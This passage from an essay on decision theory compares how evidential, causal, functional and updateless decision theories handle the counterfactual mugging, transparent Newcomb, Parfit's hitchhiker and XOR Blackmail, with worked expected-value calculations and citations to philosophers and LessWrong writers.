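The threshold of 1% comes from the size of the sums, since the prize is a hundred times the payment. With a prize of $1,000,000 and a perfect predictor, the threshold would be 0.01%. So any doubt about the coin, however slight, would lead EDT to recommend paying if the prize were large enough. Only a credence of exactly zero makes the size of the prize irrelevant, and real people are rarely entitled to that much certainty. (An agent that is sure of the coin may still wonder whether it is a simulation run by the predictor, which is a different kind of doubt.)

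### The transparent Newcomb problem

*Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. One box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other if and only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. The agent sees the million.

The rule depends only on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because a more general rule could be impossible to follow. Some agents might take both boxes when they see the million and take only the empty box when they don't. For such an agent, the predictor could not fill the box exactly when the agent takes one box.

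If the agent is certain that the million is there, the news values are:

V(one box) = 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = 1,001,000

EDT recommends taking both boxes. It would do the same if the large box were empty, since $1,000 is better than nothing. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, taking one box is good news because it suggests that the million is there, but this agent can already see the million. According to Arbital, if the agent imagines learning that it will take both boxes, it concludes that the predictor has made its first mistake, not that its eyes are deceiving it and the box is empty.

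That conclusion requires great confidence in one's eyes. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and that the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of misjudging whether the large box is full. Among agents who would take both boxes, an empty box is 99 times as common as a full one. If such an agent seems to see a million, the chance that the box is really empty is therefore close to 1%. For an agent who would take one box, the chance is only about one in a million. The news values become:

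V(one box) ≈ 999,999

V(both boxes) ≈ 990,196 + 1,000 = 991,196

EDT now recommends taking one box, but it would again recommend taking both if the chance of error were one in a million. The threshold is near one in 100,000, far below the 1% in the coin case. It is lower because the million is a thousand times the sum at stake, and because the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box but not about how the coin landed.

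The predictor must also be slightly fallible. If it were perfect, seeing the million would prove that the agent would leave the thousand. Taking both boxes would then have probability zero, so EDT could not evaluate it. Arbital avoids this problem by supposing that the predictor has been right in a couple of dozen games but not in a thousand.

Abram Demski considers some repairs in the essay *coherent care*. EDT could refuse to choose any act with probability zero, but whoever set up a problem could then force the agent into any act by making the agent certain beforehand of taking it, which Demski regards as a real defect. He prefers to assume that the agent's hand trembles, so that every act has at least a tiny probability, and then to let that probability shrink towards zero. But a rare act can be misleading evidence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes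 an agent for whom taking the best act would be a sign that cosmic rays had damaged it. EDT might wrongly prefer a worse act because the best one is evidence of damage.

The counterfactual mugging doesn't have this problem, even if p is 1. On tails the predictor asks everyone for the $100, including those it expects to refuse, so the request doesn't rule out either answer.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

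A third case, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves a rescue instead of boxes. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert without money and will die if nobody helps. A driver offers to take him to town if he will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver is very good at telling whether people will keep such promises, and leaves behind those who won't. The hitchhiker cares only about his life and his money, and he has no way to bind himself to pay.

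Under EDT, he should not pay once he is in town. Before the ride, news that he would pay would have been strong evidence that the driver would rescue him. Now he knows he is safe, and his decision can affect only his bank balance. A driver who can foresee this reasoning will leave him in the desert. According to Arbital, this case has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem under every decision theory.

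### Evidence for what the agent already knows

In all three cases, the act would have been evidence about something that matters to the agent, but the agent finds out before it chooses. It has seen the million, or arrived in town, or learned that the coin landed tails and that no $10,000 is coming. If an agent is certain of a fact F, then for any act A with a probability above zero:

Pr(F | A) = Pr(F and A) / Pr(A) = Pr(A) / Pr(A) = 1

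The act can't change the agent's credence in F, which is also why EDT and CDT agree here. The forecast in the counterfactual mugging is still unknown, but it no longer affects what the agent gets.

An agent can update on the facts without reaching these verdicts. Arbital describes timeless decision theory, which resembles functional decision theory. An agent following one form of it accepts that the large box is full and still takes only that box, because it reasons that the box would have been empty if its algorithm had produced the answer "take both". EDT's calculation includes only possibilities consistent with what the agent has seen, so a full box stays full whichever act the agent considers.

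The cases also differ in a way that EDT doesn't take into account. People who are disposed to leave the thousand usually find the million, and hitchhikers who are disposed to pay usually get home. They benefit from the disposition in the same course of events in which they give up the money. In the mugging, an agent who pays after tails loses $100 and gets nothing in return. Someone could reasonably think the hitchhiker should pay and the agent in the mugging shouldn't. Under EDT, the same calculation implies that both should keep their money.

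### The case for refusing

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as "winning". An agent who cares only about its own money can say that it doesn't.

Anthony DiGiovanni develops this answer in the 2024 essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, which is mainly about agents who are unsure which person or moment they are. He holds that an agent should choose the best available act, judged by its current beliefs. Making a commitment is an act, so an agent who hears of the game before the toss and can bind itself to pay should do so. But an agent who is "born into" the problem, already knowing that the coin landed tails, has no such commitment to honour and should refuse, because the heads world, which had equal weight before the toss, in his words "simply doesn't exist".

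On this account, an agent can consistently approve of committing to pay and still refuse to pay if it made no commitment. Committing before the toss would have been good news, but paying afterwards is bad news. The agent applies the same rule both times and gets different answers because its knowledge and options have changed.

In the discussion under the essay, a reader asks DiGiovanni whether this makes too much depend on an accident of timing. If DiGiovanni comes to think it wise to bind himself to his present beliefs, then at fifteen he might have bound himself to the beliefs he had then, had he known the arguments. The reader asks why he shouldn't correct the oversight now by acting as if he had. DiGiovanni replies that it may have been a mistake from the perspective of an earlier self choosing between plans, but that this isn't his perspective now. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency,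 but it won't persuade someone who thinks the earlier perspective has authority over the later one.

DiGiovanni also says he likes EDT because it satisfies the principle that impossible outcomes are irrelevant. Ahmed relied on much the same idea in Betting on the Past. Someone who supports EDT for this reason will find it hard to object when the theory ignores the $10,000 after tails.

But the principle needs careful wording because, as a commenter under the LessWrong post *decision theory and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes* points out, what counts as impossible depends on what one knows. In the counterfactual mugging, the large reward becomes impossible only when the agent learns the result of the toss. The commenter suggests restricting the principle to outcomes that are impossible at the time of the decision. The restricted principle supports refusing, but it assumes that the agent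 should decide from its present state of knowledge, and people who would pay reject that assumption.

### The prizes that refusers miss

If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would refuse to pay after tails never receives the $10,000 on heads. Agents who follow EDT also rarely see the million in the transparent box, which is empty for 99 out of 100 of them when the predictor is right 99% of the time.

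One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, as David Lewis puts it in *Why Aincha Rich*, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" In the ordinary Newcomb problem, defenders of EDT can put this question to defenders of CDT, but Arbital uses the transparent version to put it to both. If EDT recommends taking both boxes here, its defenders have to reply, as two-boxers do in the original problem, that the predictor has chosen to penalise rational behaviour and it is too late to do anything about that.

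Demski thinks this counts against the theory. He distinguishes advising someone already in a situation from designing a procedure that will face the whole problem. To test a design, one puts it into the problem from the start, lets the predictor respond to it, and works out how well it does on average. By that standard, a design does better if it leaves the thousand in the transparent Newcomb problem and pays in the counterfactual mugging.

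DiGiovanni objects to this kind of test in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, an essay from March 2026. He argues that one can't choose a decision theory by asking which performs best, because the theories disagree about what counts as performing better under uncertainty. Among all agents who enter the transparent Newcomb problem, those who would leave the thousand are much richer on average, but among those looking at a full box, the ones who take both are $1,000 richer. Similarly, payers in the counterfactual mugging do better on average over both results of the coin, but among the agents whom the predictor asks for money, refusers do better by $100.

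Demski's test uses the first of each pair of comparisons, and EDT uses the second. A defender of EDT can reply that an agent who sees a full box, or faces the predictor after tails, knows it belongs to the smaller group. But then the defender can't cite one-boxers' greater winnings in the ordinary Newcomb problem without explaining why that comparison is the right one there. They can answer that an agent who can't see into the box doesn't yet know whether it is full, and the agent's choice is still evidence about that.

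## Similar cases in which the theory pays

An EDT agent refuses to pay after tails because the predictor's forecast no longer affects the agent's money. When the forecast still affects the agent's money after the coin has landed, EDT can recommend paying the $100.

### The symmetric mugging

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It tells the agent the result, waits for an answer, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it had predicted that the agent would pay if the coin had landed the other way. Two LessWrong contributors thought of this case independently. "Symmetric mugging" would be a more descriptive name for it.

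If the predictor is perfect, the agent's winnings depend on what it is disposed to do on each side:

| Agent's disposition | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | gains $9,900 | gains $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | loses $100 | gains $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | gains $10,000 | loses $100 |
| Refuse on both sides | gains nothing | gains nothing |

Suppose the coin has landed tails. Let a be the probability that the predictor expected the agent to pay on heads, given that the agent pays now, and let b be the same probability given that it refuses now. The news values are:

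V(pay) = 10,000a − 100

V(refuse) = 10,000b

EDT pays when a − b is greater than 0.01, which means that paying raises the probability of the prize by more than one percentage point. If the predictor is perfect and the agent is sure that it would act the same way on both sides, a is 1 and b is 0, so paying scores $9,900 and refusing scores $0.

A much weaker connection is enough. Suppose the agent thinks that if it pays on tails, there is an 80% chance it would have paid on heads, and that if it refuses on tails, the chance is 30%. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, a is 0.74 and b is 0.34. Paying then scores $7,300 and refusing scores $3,400.

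A CDT agent refuses, because the predictor has already made its forecast and refusing saves $100 whatever the forecast was. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a case that divides EDT and CDT in the same way. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An EDT agent cooperates, because cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates too, while a CDT agent defects. The twin's counterpart in the symmetric mugging is the agent as it would have been if the coin had landed the other way.

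### Counterfactual conduct and counterfactual prizes

Some readers on LessWrong took the symmetric mugging as an argument against making decisions by considering only possibilities consistent with what one knows. They reasoned that an agent who decides this way will ignore what it would have done on the other side, refuse to pay on both sides and get nothing, while an agent who follows the best plan always gets $9,900.

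After the coin lands tails, EDT considers only possibilities in which it landed tails, yet EDT still pays. These possibilities differ in what the predictor forecast. The agent doesn't yet know the forecast, and its choice is evidence about it.

EDT can therefore give weight to what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose, when something in the actual world depends on it. People often do the same. A landlord might let a flat only to someone she expects to report a leak promptly. The tenant gets the flat even if the pipes never leak, and an applicant who reports a broken doorbell gives her some evidence that he would report a leak.

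In the original mugging, nobody will receive the prize once the coin has landed tails. An agent can consistently pay in the symmetric case and refuse in the original one, because only in the symmetric case could paying be evidence that it is about to receive money.

### When the two dispositions come apart

EDT's recommendation in the symmetric mugging depends on a link between what the agent does on tails and what it would have done on heads. The link is plausible if the agent reaches its decision without using the fact of which side came up, since it could have reasoned the same way had the coin landed on the other side. Similarly, twins in a prisoner's dilemma can reason alike even if one sits in a green room and the other in a blue one.

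An agent that treats the two sides of the coin differently may lack this link. For example, it might think heads is lucky and pay only then. The predictor might also ask for different sums, say $100 on tails and $9,000 on heads. Paying $100 is only limited evidence that the agent would pay $9,000. The agent should still pay the $100 on tails if doing so raises the probability of the prize by one percentage point, but paying the $9,000 on heads would require a rise of 90 points.

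The link also fails if the agent already knows what it would have done on heads. Suppose that before the toss it signed an order telling its bank to pay on heads, but left the decision on tails open. Its choice on tails is then no evidence about what it would have done on heads, so a equals b and paying only loses $100. The same happens if the agent rolls a die to decide on tails and would have made a separate roll on heads. Neither roll is evidence about the other, although the decision to use a die on tails might be evidence about what the agent would have decided on heads.

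Self-knowledge can also weaken the link, as in the tickle defence. Suppose the agent is confident that its reasoning favours paying whichever way the coin lands, and thinks that it would refuse now only through a momentary slip. Refusing would then not be evidence that it would have refused on heads, so EDT would recommend keeping the $100. But an agent that can foresee this has less reason to be confident that it would have paid on heads. The simple calculation works best for an agent that doesn't know what it will conclude until it has finished reasoning.

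### XOR Blackmail

People who act on the evidence end up richer in the symmetric mugging, but in XOR Blackmail a predictor exploits the same habit to take their money. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means exactly one of two statements is true.

The case first appeared in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* under the name Evidential Blackmail. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code, finds out whether the scandal is coming. If there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay, the researcher sends a message asking for $100 million. The researcher explains this rule in the message but doesn't reveal which condition holds.

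Yudkowsky and Soares replaced the scandal with termites. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has a termite infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty learns whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. It sends the letter if and only if she has termites or would pay, but not both. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify the probability of termites, but 1% makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

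The letter arrives. If the predictor is perfect and the homeowner pays, she has no termites and loses only the $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000:

V(pay) = −1,000

V(refuse) = −1,000,000

Under EDT, she should pay this demand and any other below $1,000,000, since she would expect to lose that much by refusing.

Before any letter arrives, the plans look very different:

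| Plan | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

The expected values of the plans, judged ex ante, are:

Plan to pay: (0.01 × −1,000,000) + (0.99 × −1,000) = −10,990

Plan to refuse: (0.01 × −1,000,000) + (0.99 × 0) = −10,000

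The plan to refuse is $990 better than the plan to pay. The gap is far larger in the original version with the scandal, where a plan to pay has an expected cost of $100.2 million and a plan to refuse costs $0.6 million.

Being a payer changes when the letter comes, but payers have termites exactly as often as refusers do. Suppose 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 100 in each group have termites. Among the payers, the 9,900 with sound houses receive letters and pay a total of $9.9 million, while the 100 with termites receive no letter. Among the refusers, only the 100 with termites receive letters.

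For each homeowner who receives a letter, paying is nevertheless excellent evidence that she has no termites. Before the letter, paying and having termites are independent, so the probability of termites is 1% whether or not she would pay. The letter creates a correlation between them. Similarly, if a lamp lights only when exactly one of two switches is up, you can't infer one switch's position from the other's until you see that the lamp is on. Then, if you find the first switch up, you know that the second is down.

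### A predictor that makes mistakes

EDT pays even if the predictor is far from perfect. Suppose its forecast is right with probability p, whichever act the homeowner performs and whether or not she has termites. It sends the letter when exactly one of "she has termites" and "I expect her to pay" is true. After the letter, the probability of termites is:

Given that she pays: 0.01(1 − p) / [0.01(1 − p) + 0.99p]

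Given that she refuses: 0.01p / [0.01p + 0.99(1 − p)]

| Accuracy p | Termites, given that she pays | Termites, given that she refuses | News value of paying | News value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 50% | −$1,102 | −$500,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 8.3% | −$2,121 | −$83,333 |
| 0.6 | 0.67% | 1.49% | −$7,689 | −$14,925 |
| 0.51 | 0.96% | 1.04% | −$10,612 | −$10,404 |

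At an accuracy of 0.99, only half of the refusers who receive letters have termites, because infestations are so rare that mistaken letters to refusers with sound houses are as common as correct letters to refusers with termites. Refusing is still much worse news than paying. The recommendation to pay changes only when the accuracy falls to about 0.513, where paying no longer lowers the probability of termites by the 0.1 percentage points needed to justify $1,000.

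These figures assume that the homeowner is sure she is not a simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that doubt about this would make her reasoning "more updateless".

### The charge of buying good news

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the rational response to the letter is to refuse. The letter is good news for someone who pays and bad news for someone who doesn't, but neither response affects whether there are termites. Anyone who can predict an EDT agent can therefore reliably take its money. Levinstein and Soares (2020) also use XOR Blackmail as their counterexample to EDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

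A homeowner who follows CDT refuses to pay because paying cannot remove termites. If she knows that she will refuse, she can conclude from the letter that her house is infested, but she still keeps her $1,000. A homeowner who follows functional decision theory also refuses, because the output of her decision procedure affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites.

Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *termite dilemma*, objects to the word "blackmail" because people don't normally use it for a case like this. The predictor threatens nothing, and in his version it states in the letter that it did not put the termites there. He also points out that the predictor could make money by finding followers of EDT whose houses are free of termites and sending letters only to them. Each payment would make the letter true. People who refuse to pay would receive letters only if they had termites,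 so for them the letter would be a free warning.

The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because termites don't influence the homeowner's decision, so there is no desire or hunch for her to notice. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that she pays even with perfect self-knowledge. MIRI, the research institute where both worked, likewise says that the modifications that make EDT recommend smoking in the smoking lesion case don't make it recommend refusing to pay in XOR Blackmail.

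Jeffrey proposed one such modification, ratification, which asks whether an agent would still favour an act once confident of choosing it. Suppose the homeowner is 99.9% sure that she will pay. Since she has received the letter and the predictor is perfect, she is also 99.9% sure that her house is sound. But she would still regard refusing as proof of termites, so she still prefers to pay. To stop her, one would have to give paying a probability of exactly zero, so that EDT could not evaluate it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory that needs the right answer supplied in advance does not qualify as the correct account of rational choice.

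This strengthens the charge against EDT. The homeowner can be almost certain that she has no termites, and certain that paying won't affect whether she has them, yet under EDT she should still spend $1,000. Paying even gives her little reassurance, because she expected to pay and already had most of the good news.

Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR Blackmail supports the comparison with an ostrich, but they think that Torture, their case of the prisoner and the signal, supports it more strongly. Torture requires only a prisoner who can predict his own behaviour, not an exotic predictor. The prisoner also tampers with the signal itself, while the homeowner in XOR Blackmail doesn't alter the letter.

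### What a defender can say

A defender of EDT can accept all of these calculations and still recommend paying. Isaacs and Levinstein reject the theory but fairly describe the intuition behind it, which is that to work out how much utility an act would bring, one should consider only worlds in which one performs it. Given the letter and a perfect predictor, the homeowner's house is sound in every world where she pays and infested in every world where she refuses. Among the 20,000 homeowners above, the 9,900 who received the letter and paid lost $1,000 each, while the 100 who received it and refused lost $1,000,000 each.

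If the homeowner pays and concludes that she has no termites, she is right. So she isn't deceiving herself either, unlike an ostrich with its head in the sand, which feels safer but is in as much danger as before.

The dispute is over how to read the sentence "if I pay, I have no termites". In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Nate Soares argues that the homeowner should not say this even after receiving the letter, because her act cannot affect the infestation. In his view, she should compare the outcomes of paying and refusing across all the worlds she considered possible before the letter came, including those in which it never arrives. A defender of EDT reads the sentence as a statement about evidence, which the letter makes true. Soares's method gets the better result on average, but it requires the homeowner to set aside the fact that she has received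 the letter, whereas CDT refuses to pay without requiring this.

Changing the predictor's behaviour reveals a drawback of the evidential reading. Suppose that, once a year, the predictor forecasts whether the homeowner would pay on receiving a letter. It infests her house if it expects her to refuse, leaves the house alone if it expects her to pay, and sends the letter either way. If the predictor is perfect and there is no other source of termites, paying again scores −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000. A disposition to pay keeps houses free of termites in this case but not in XOR Blackmail, yet once the letter arrives, EDT gives each act the same score in both cases.

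A committed evidentialist can answer that the difference doesn't matter to someone who already has the letter, because in both cases she should expect a sound house if she pays and an infested one if she refuses. But many people think she should care precisely about whether paying protects houses, and the news values calculated after the letter arrives don't reflect that.

### Opposite reversals

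In both the original mugging and XOR Blackmail, the best plan before the agent learns anything differs from the act that EDT recommends afterwards. The reversals go in opposite directions. With a perfect predictor, the figures are:

| | Best plan ex ante | EDT's choice after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | pay (+$4,950 against $0) | refuse ($0 against −$100) |
| XOR Blackmail | refuse (−$10,000 against −$10,990) | pay (−$1,000 against −$1,000,000) |

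Learning that the coin landed tails makes a correlation irrelevant, whereas learning that the letter has arrived creates one.

Making agents more or less willing to pay would therefore not remove both reversals. An agent that always paid predictors would follow the best plan in the mugging but lose money to the blackmailer. If it never paid, it would be safe from the blackmailer but would miss the $10,000 whenever the mugger's coin landed heads.

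The counterfactual mugging gives no reason to prefer EDT or CDT, since both recommend refusing to pay after tails. XOR Blackmail does bear on the choice, because CDT recommends refusing both before and after the letter arrives, while EDT recommends refusing before it arrives and paying afterwards.

Someone who defends EDT's refusal in the mugging by saying that the heads world doesn't exist should also ignore the worlds in which no letter came. But ignoring those worlds removes the main argument against the plan of paying the blackmailer. Someone who thinks the agent should stick to the plan that was best at the outset will favor paying the mugger and refusing the blackmailer. One could also refuse both because neither payment does the agent any good, but that is a causal reason, so EDT can't use it.

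## Before the coin lands: choosing a plan instead of an act

An EDT agent refuses to pay after tails because it then knows that no prize is coming. The same scoring rule gives a different answer if the agent applies it earlier, to plans instead of acts. A plan specifies what the agent does in each situation it might meet. The agent faces only one choice in the counterfactual mugging, so it has two plans to compare: pay if the predictor asks for the $100, or refuse.

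### What each plan is worth

Suppose the agent doesn't yet know how the coin lands, and the predictor's forecast is right with probability p whichever plan the agent follows. An agent that plans to pay receives $10,000 on heads if the forecast is right, and loses $100 on tails. An agent that plans to refuse receives $10,000 on heads only if the forecast is wrong, and never loses anything:

V(plan to pay) = ½ × p × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 5,000p − 50

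V(plan to refuse) = ½ × (1 − p) × 10,000 = 5,000 − 5,000p

With a perfect predictor, the plan to pay is worth $4,950 and the plan to refuse is worth nothing. If the predictor is right with probability p, paying is the better plan when 10,000p is greater than 5,050, which means p must exceed 0.505.

| Accuracy p | Plan to pay | Plan to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| 0.505 | $2,475 | $2,475 |
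| 0.6 | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 0.9 | $4,450 | $500 |
| 1 | $4,950 | $0 |

As in Newcomb's problem, the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss for evidential decision theory to favor a plan to pay. The correlation between the agent's conduct and the forecast matters here because the agent's credence in heads is still one half.

### Binding oneself in advance

An EDT agent that learns of the game before the toss can treat making a commitment as an act and calculate its expected value. Suppose someone offers it a contract like Nesov's, with a penalty of more than $100 for refusing to pay. If the agent signs, it will pay on tails, so signing is worth $4,950 with a perfect predictor. If it doesn't sign, it expects to refuse on tails, so not signing is worth nothing. The agent would therefore pay up to $4,950 for the contract. At an accuracy of 0.9, it would pay up to $3,950.

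Signing can be worthwhile even after the coin has landed, as long as the agent hasn't learned the result. If h is the agent's credence in heads and the predictor is perfect, signing has an expected gain of 10,000h and an expected cost of 100(1 − h). The agent therefore benefits from signing even after seeing strong evidence of tails, provided h is still above 1/101, just under 1%. Once the agent is certain of tails, it has no reason to sign.

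Whether a CDT agent signs depends on when the predictor makes its forecast. If the forecast comes after the signing, the signature can influence it, and CDT recommends signing. If the forecast comes first, CDT counts only the $50 that the commitment costs on average and recommends against signing. Christopher Meacham (2009) makes this point about Newcomb's problem in *Binding and Its Consequences*. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, a CDT agent will take both boxes even if it can bind itself. An EDT agent signs in either case if the forecast takes account of the contract, because signing is then good evidence about the forecast.

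### Updateless EDT

An agent that first hears of the game after the coin lands tails has made no commitment to pay, and ordinary EDT recommends refusing. Several philosophers and researchers have proposed rules under which the agent pays anyway. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the idea behind these rules as an agent realising that it would have liked to commit to a course of action, and acting as if it had.

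Updateless EDT is the proposal closest to the original theory. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, defines it as taking the available act that belongs to the best plan, judged by some prior. A prior is the credences that the agent held, or might have held, before it learned certain facts. The agent uses the prior to work out the news value of each plan, picks the best one and takes the act that plan assigns to its present situation. In the counterfactual mugging, the best plan is to pay if the coin lands tails, so the agent hands over the $100 even though it knows the coin landed tails.

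Choosing among plans is not enough to produce this result. If the agent compares the plans after it has updated on tails, the plan to pay is worth −$100 and the plan to refuse is worth $0. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* therefore uses the word "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection". Updating makes no difference when the agent observes nothing before it chooses. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, for example, updated and prior credences are the same, so updateless EDT cooperates just as ordinary EDT does.

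An updateless agent still uses what it learns. Its plan may be to carry an umbrella if the forecast is for rain and to leave it at home otherwise, so the agent must check the forecast to follow the plan. But it doesn't rank the plans again based on what it has learned.

The rule does not always favour paying. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* applies it to a blackmailer who predicts how an agent would respond to a threat. An agent that would pay can expect blackmail, so the best plan is to refuse, and the agent sticks to that plan even if it observes that the blackmailer has released a virus. By the same reasoning, updateless EDT refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail, where ordinary EDT pays once the letter has arrived. The paper identifies choosing plans this way as the first of two ideas behind updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

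### Keeping a low card hidden

The card game in *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, shows what updateless choice can achieve without coin tosses or strange bargains. Alice is equally likely to hold a high or a low card, and she may show it to Bob before he estimates the probability b that it is high. Bob can predict how she behaves. Alice loses b² dollars whichever card she holds. Bob loses b² dollars if the card is low and (1 − b)² if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief.

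Alice has four simple plans:

| Plan | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every card | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only low cards | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only high cards | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show no cards | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice shows only some of her cards, Bob can identify the hidden ones. He stays at b = 0.5 only if she never shows a card, which costs her 0.5² dollars, or 25 cents, each time. Randomising doesn't help her. If she shows half of her low cards, a hidden card is high with probability two-thirds, and her average loss is about 33 cents.

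Suppose she draws a low card. Showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs her 25 cents, so EDT and CDT both recommend showing it. Bob can predict this, so an Alice who follows either theory loses a dollar whenever her card is high. An updateless Alice hides the low card and loses 25 cents, but the same plan saves her 75 cents when the card is high. Demski and Garrabrant say that updateless decision theory can "keep secrets", because the agent isn't tempted to reveal the card after seeing it.

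### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham reaches a similar rule in a different way. He calls it "committal" decision theory in the 2009 draft of his paper, but it is now better known as cohesive decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should perform the acts it would have bound itself to perform at the very start, if it could have.

Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy as a function from decision problems to acts, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences, its utilities and the acts available. Such a strategy covers every choice that the agent might ever face. Each strategy CS has a score:

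Score(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, and iu(w) is the utility that the agent initially gave to w. In the evidential version, ic(w : CS) is the agent's initial credence in w given that the agent follows the strategy. In the causal version, ic(w : CS) is roughly the agent's initial credence that w would come about if the agent followed the strategy. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act that strategy now prescribes.

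Under the evidential version, the agent pays after tails if its initial credences give heads and tails equal weight and treat the mugging as the only relevant possibility of its kind. The agent needs no willpower, foresight or prior commitment. Meacham says this distinguishes his rule from earlier proposals by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen.

The formula uses the agent's initial values as well as its initial credences. Suppose someone begins by caring only about the happiness of sentient beings and later comes to care only about money. The best strategy by her initial utilities is to keep promoting happiness, so the formula requires this even after she has stopped caring about it. Meacham offers a variant that avoids this problem by using the agent's current utilities and averaging over the initial credences that the agent now thinks it might have had.

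Both versions of the formula have another awkward result. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes there. Going and not drinking scores higher than staying at home, so the rule recommends going. It scores each strategy on the assumption that she will follow it, ignoring the chance that she won't. Ordinary EDT accounts for that chance and recommends staying away.

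### Choosing the output of a procedure

The third proposal is Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, which also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent asks what follows if its decision procedure outputs "pay" when told that the coin landed tails and asked for $100. The agent then loses $100 on tails, but on heads it receives $10,000 from a predictor that works out what the same procedure would output for the same input. Paying therefore gains $4,950 on average, but only if the agent still gives weight to heads. If it first reduces its credence in heads to zero, paying only loses it $100. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* accordingly analyses functional decision theory as a combination of updatelessness and an alternative notion of causality.

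That notion of causality separates functional decision theory from updateless EDT. Suppose the predictor sorts people by education and blood pressure, as Neal's ordinary predictors do, and never examines how the agent reasons. If its forecasts still match the agent's plan more than 50.5% of the time, given everything in the prior, an agent following updateless EDT pays, because the plan is evidence about the forecast. An agent following functional decision theory refuses, because the forecast doesn't depend on the output of its decision procedure, so a plan to pay costs $50 on average and gains nothing. Both agents pay Nesov's predictor because it works out what they would do.

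### Why the earlier viewpoint might have authority

Under each of these rules, an agent that knows the coin landed tails ranks its options as if it didn't know this. One argument for doing so appeals to stable preferences. Suppose someone plans to have a picnic if the day is dry and to visit a museum if it rains. When she learns that it is raining, she goes to the museum without changing her mind, because her plan already covered rain. An EDT agent that hears of the mugging before the toss does change its mind. It first wants its later self to pay on tails, but when it learns that the coin landed tails, it wants to refuse. If its values haven't changed and nothing unforeseen has happened, the reversal looks like a fault in how it decides.

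Defenders of ordinary EDT can answer that the agent wanted more money before the toss and still does. It valued paying on tails only as part of a plan that also offered a prize on heads, and once the coin has landed tails, only the loss is left.

A second argument is that paying gives the best average result over both sides of the coin. DiGiovanni's objection applies here too, since the averages differ if they are taken only over the agents whom the predictor asks for money. But Meacham's version of the argument uses EDT's own standard. He asks whether a theory recommends itself, meaning whether the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their values or stray from the theory, because any theory might advise them to follow a different one. EDT still fails the test in the transparent Newcomb problem. Before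 the agent sees the boxes, the strategy of taking only the large box has a far higher news value than the strategy EDT's followers carry out. EDT also fails in the mugging, where its followers' strategy has a news value of $0 and the payer's has a news value of $4,950.

An EDT agent that can bind itself passes the test, because it commits itself to the better strategy. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that the theory isn't to blame for bad results that only agents who can't bind themselves get. Meacham disagrees, arguing that a problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem, with more acts to choose from, so doing well in it doesn't excuse doing badly in the original. He notes that omniscience would also help an agent, but we don't ignore a theory's odd advice to agents who aren't omniscient.

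Joe Carlsmith gives the argument a practical form in *Can you control the past?*. In the desert, Parfit's hitchhiker would gladly strap a bomb to his arm if it were set to explode unless he paid the driver in town. The bomb would make paying the obvious choice once he arrived. But if he would go to such trouble to make himself pay, he could simply pay. An agent that can do this doesn't need a bomb or a lawyer to commit itself.

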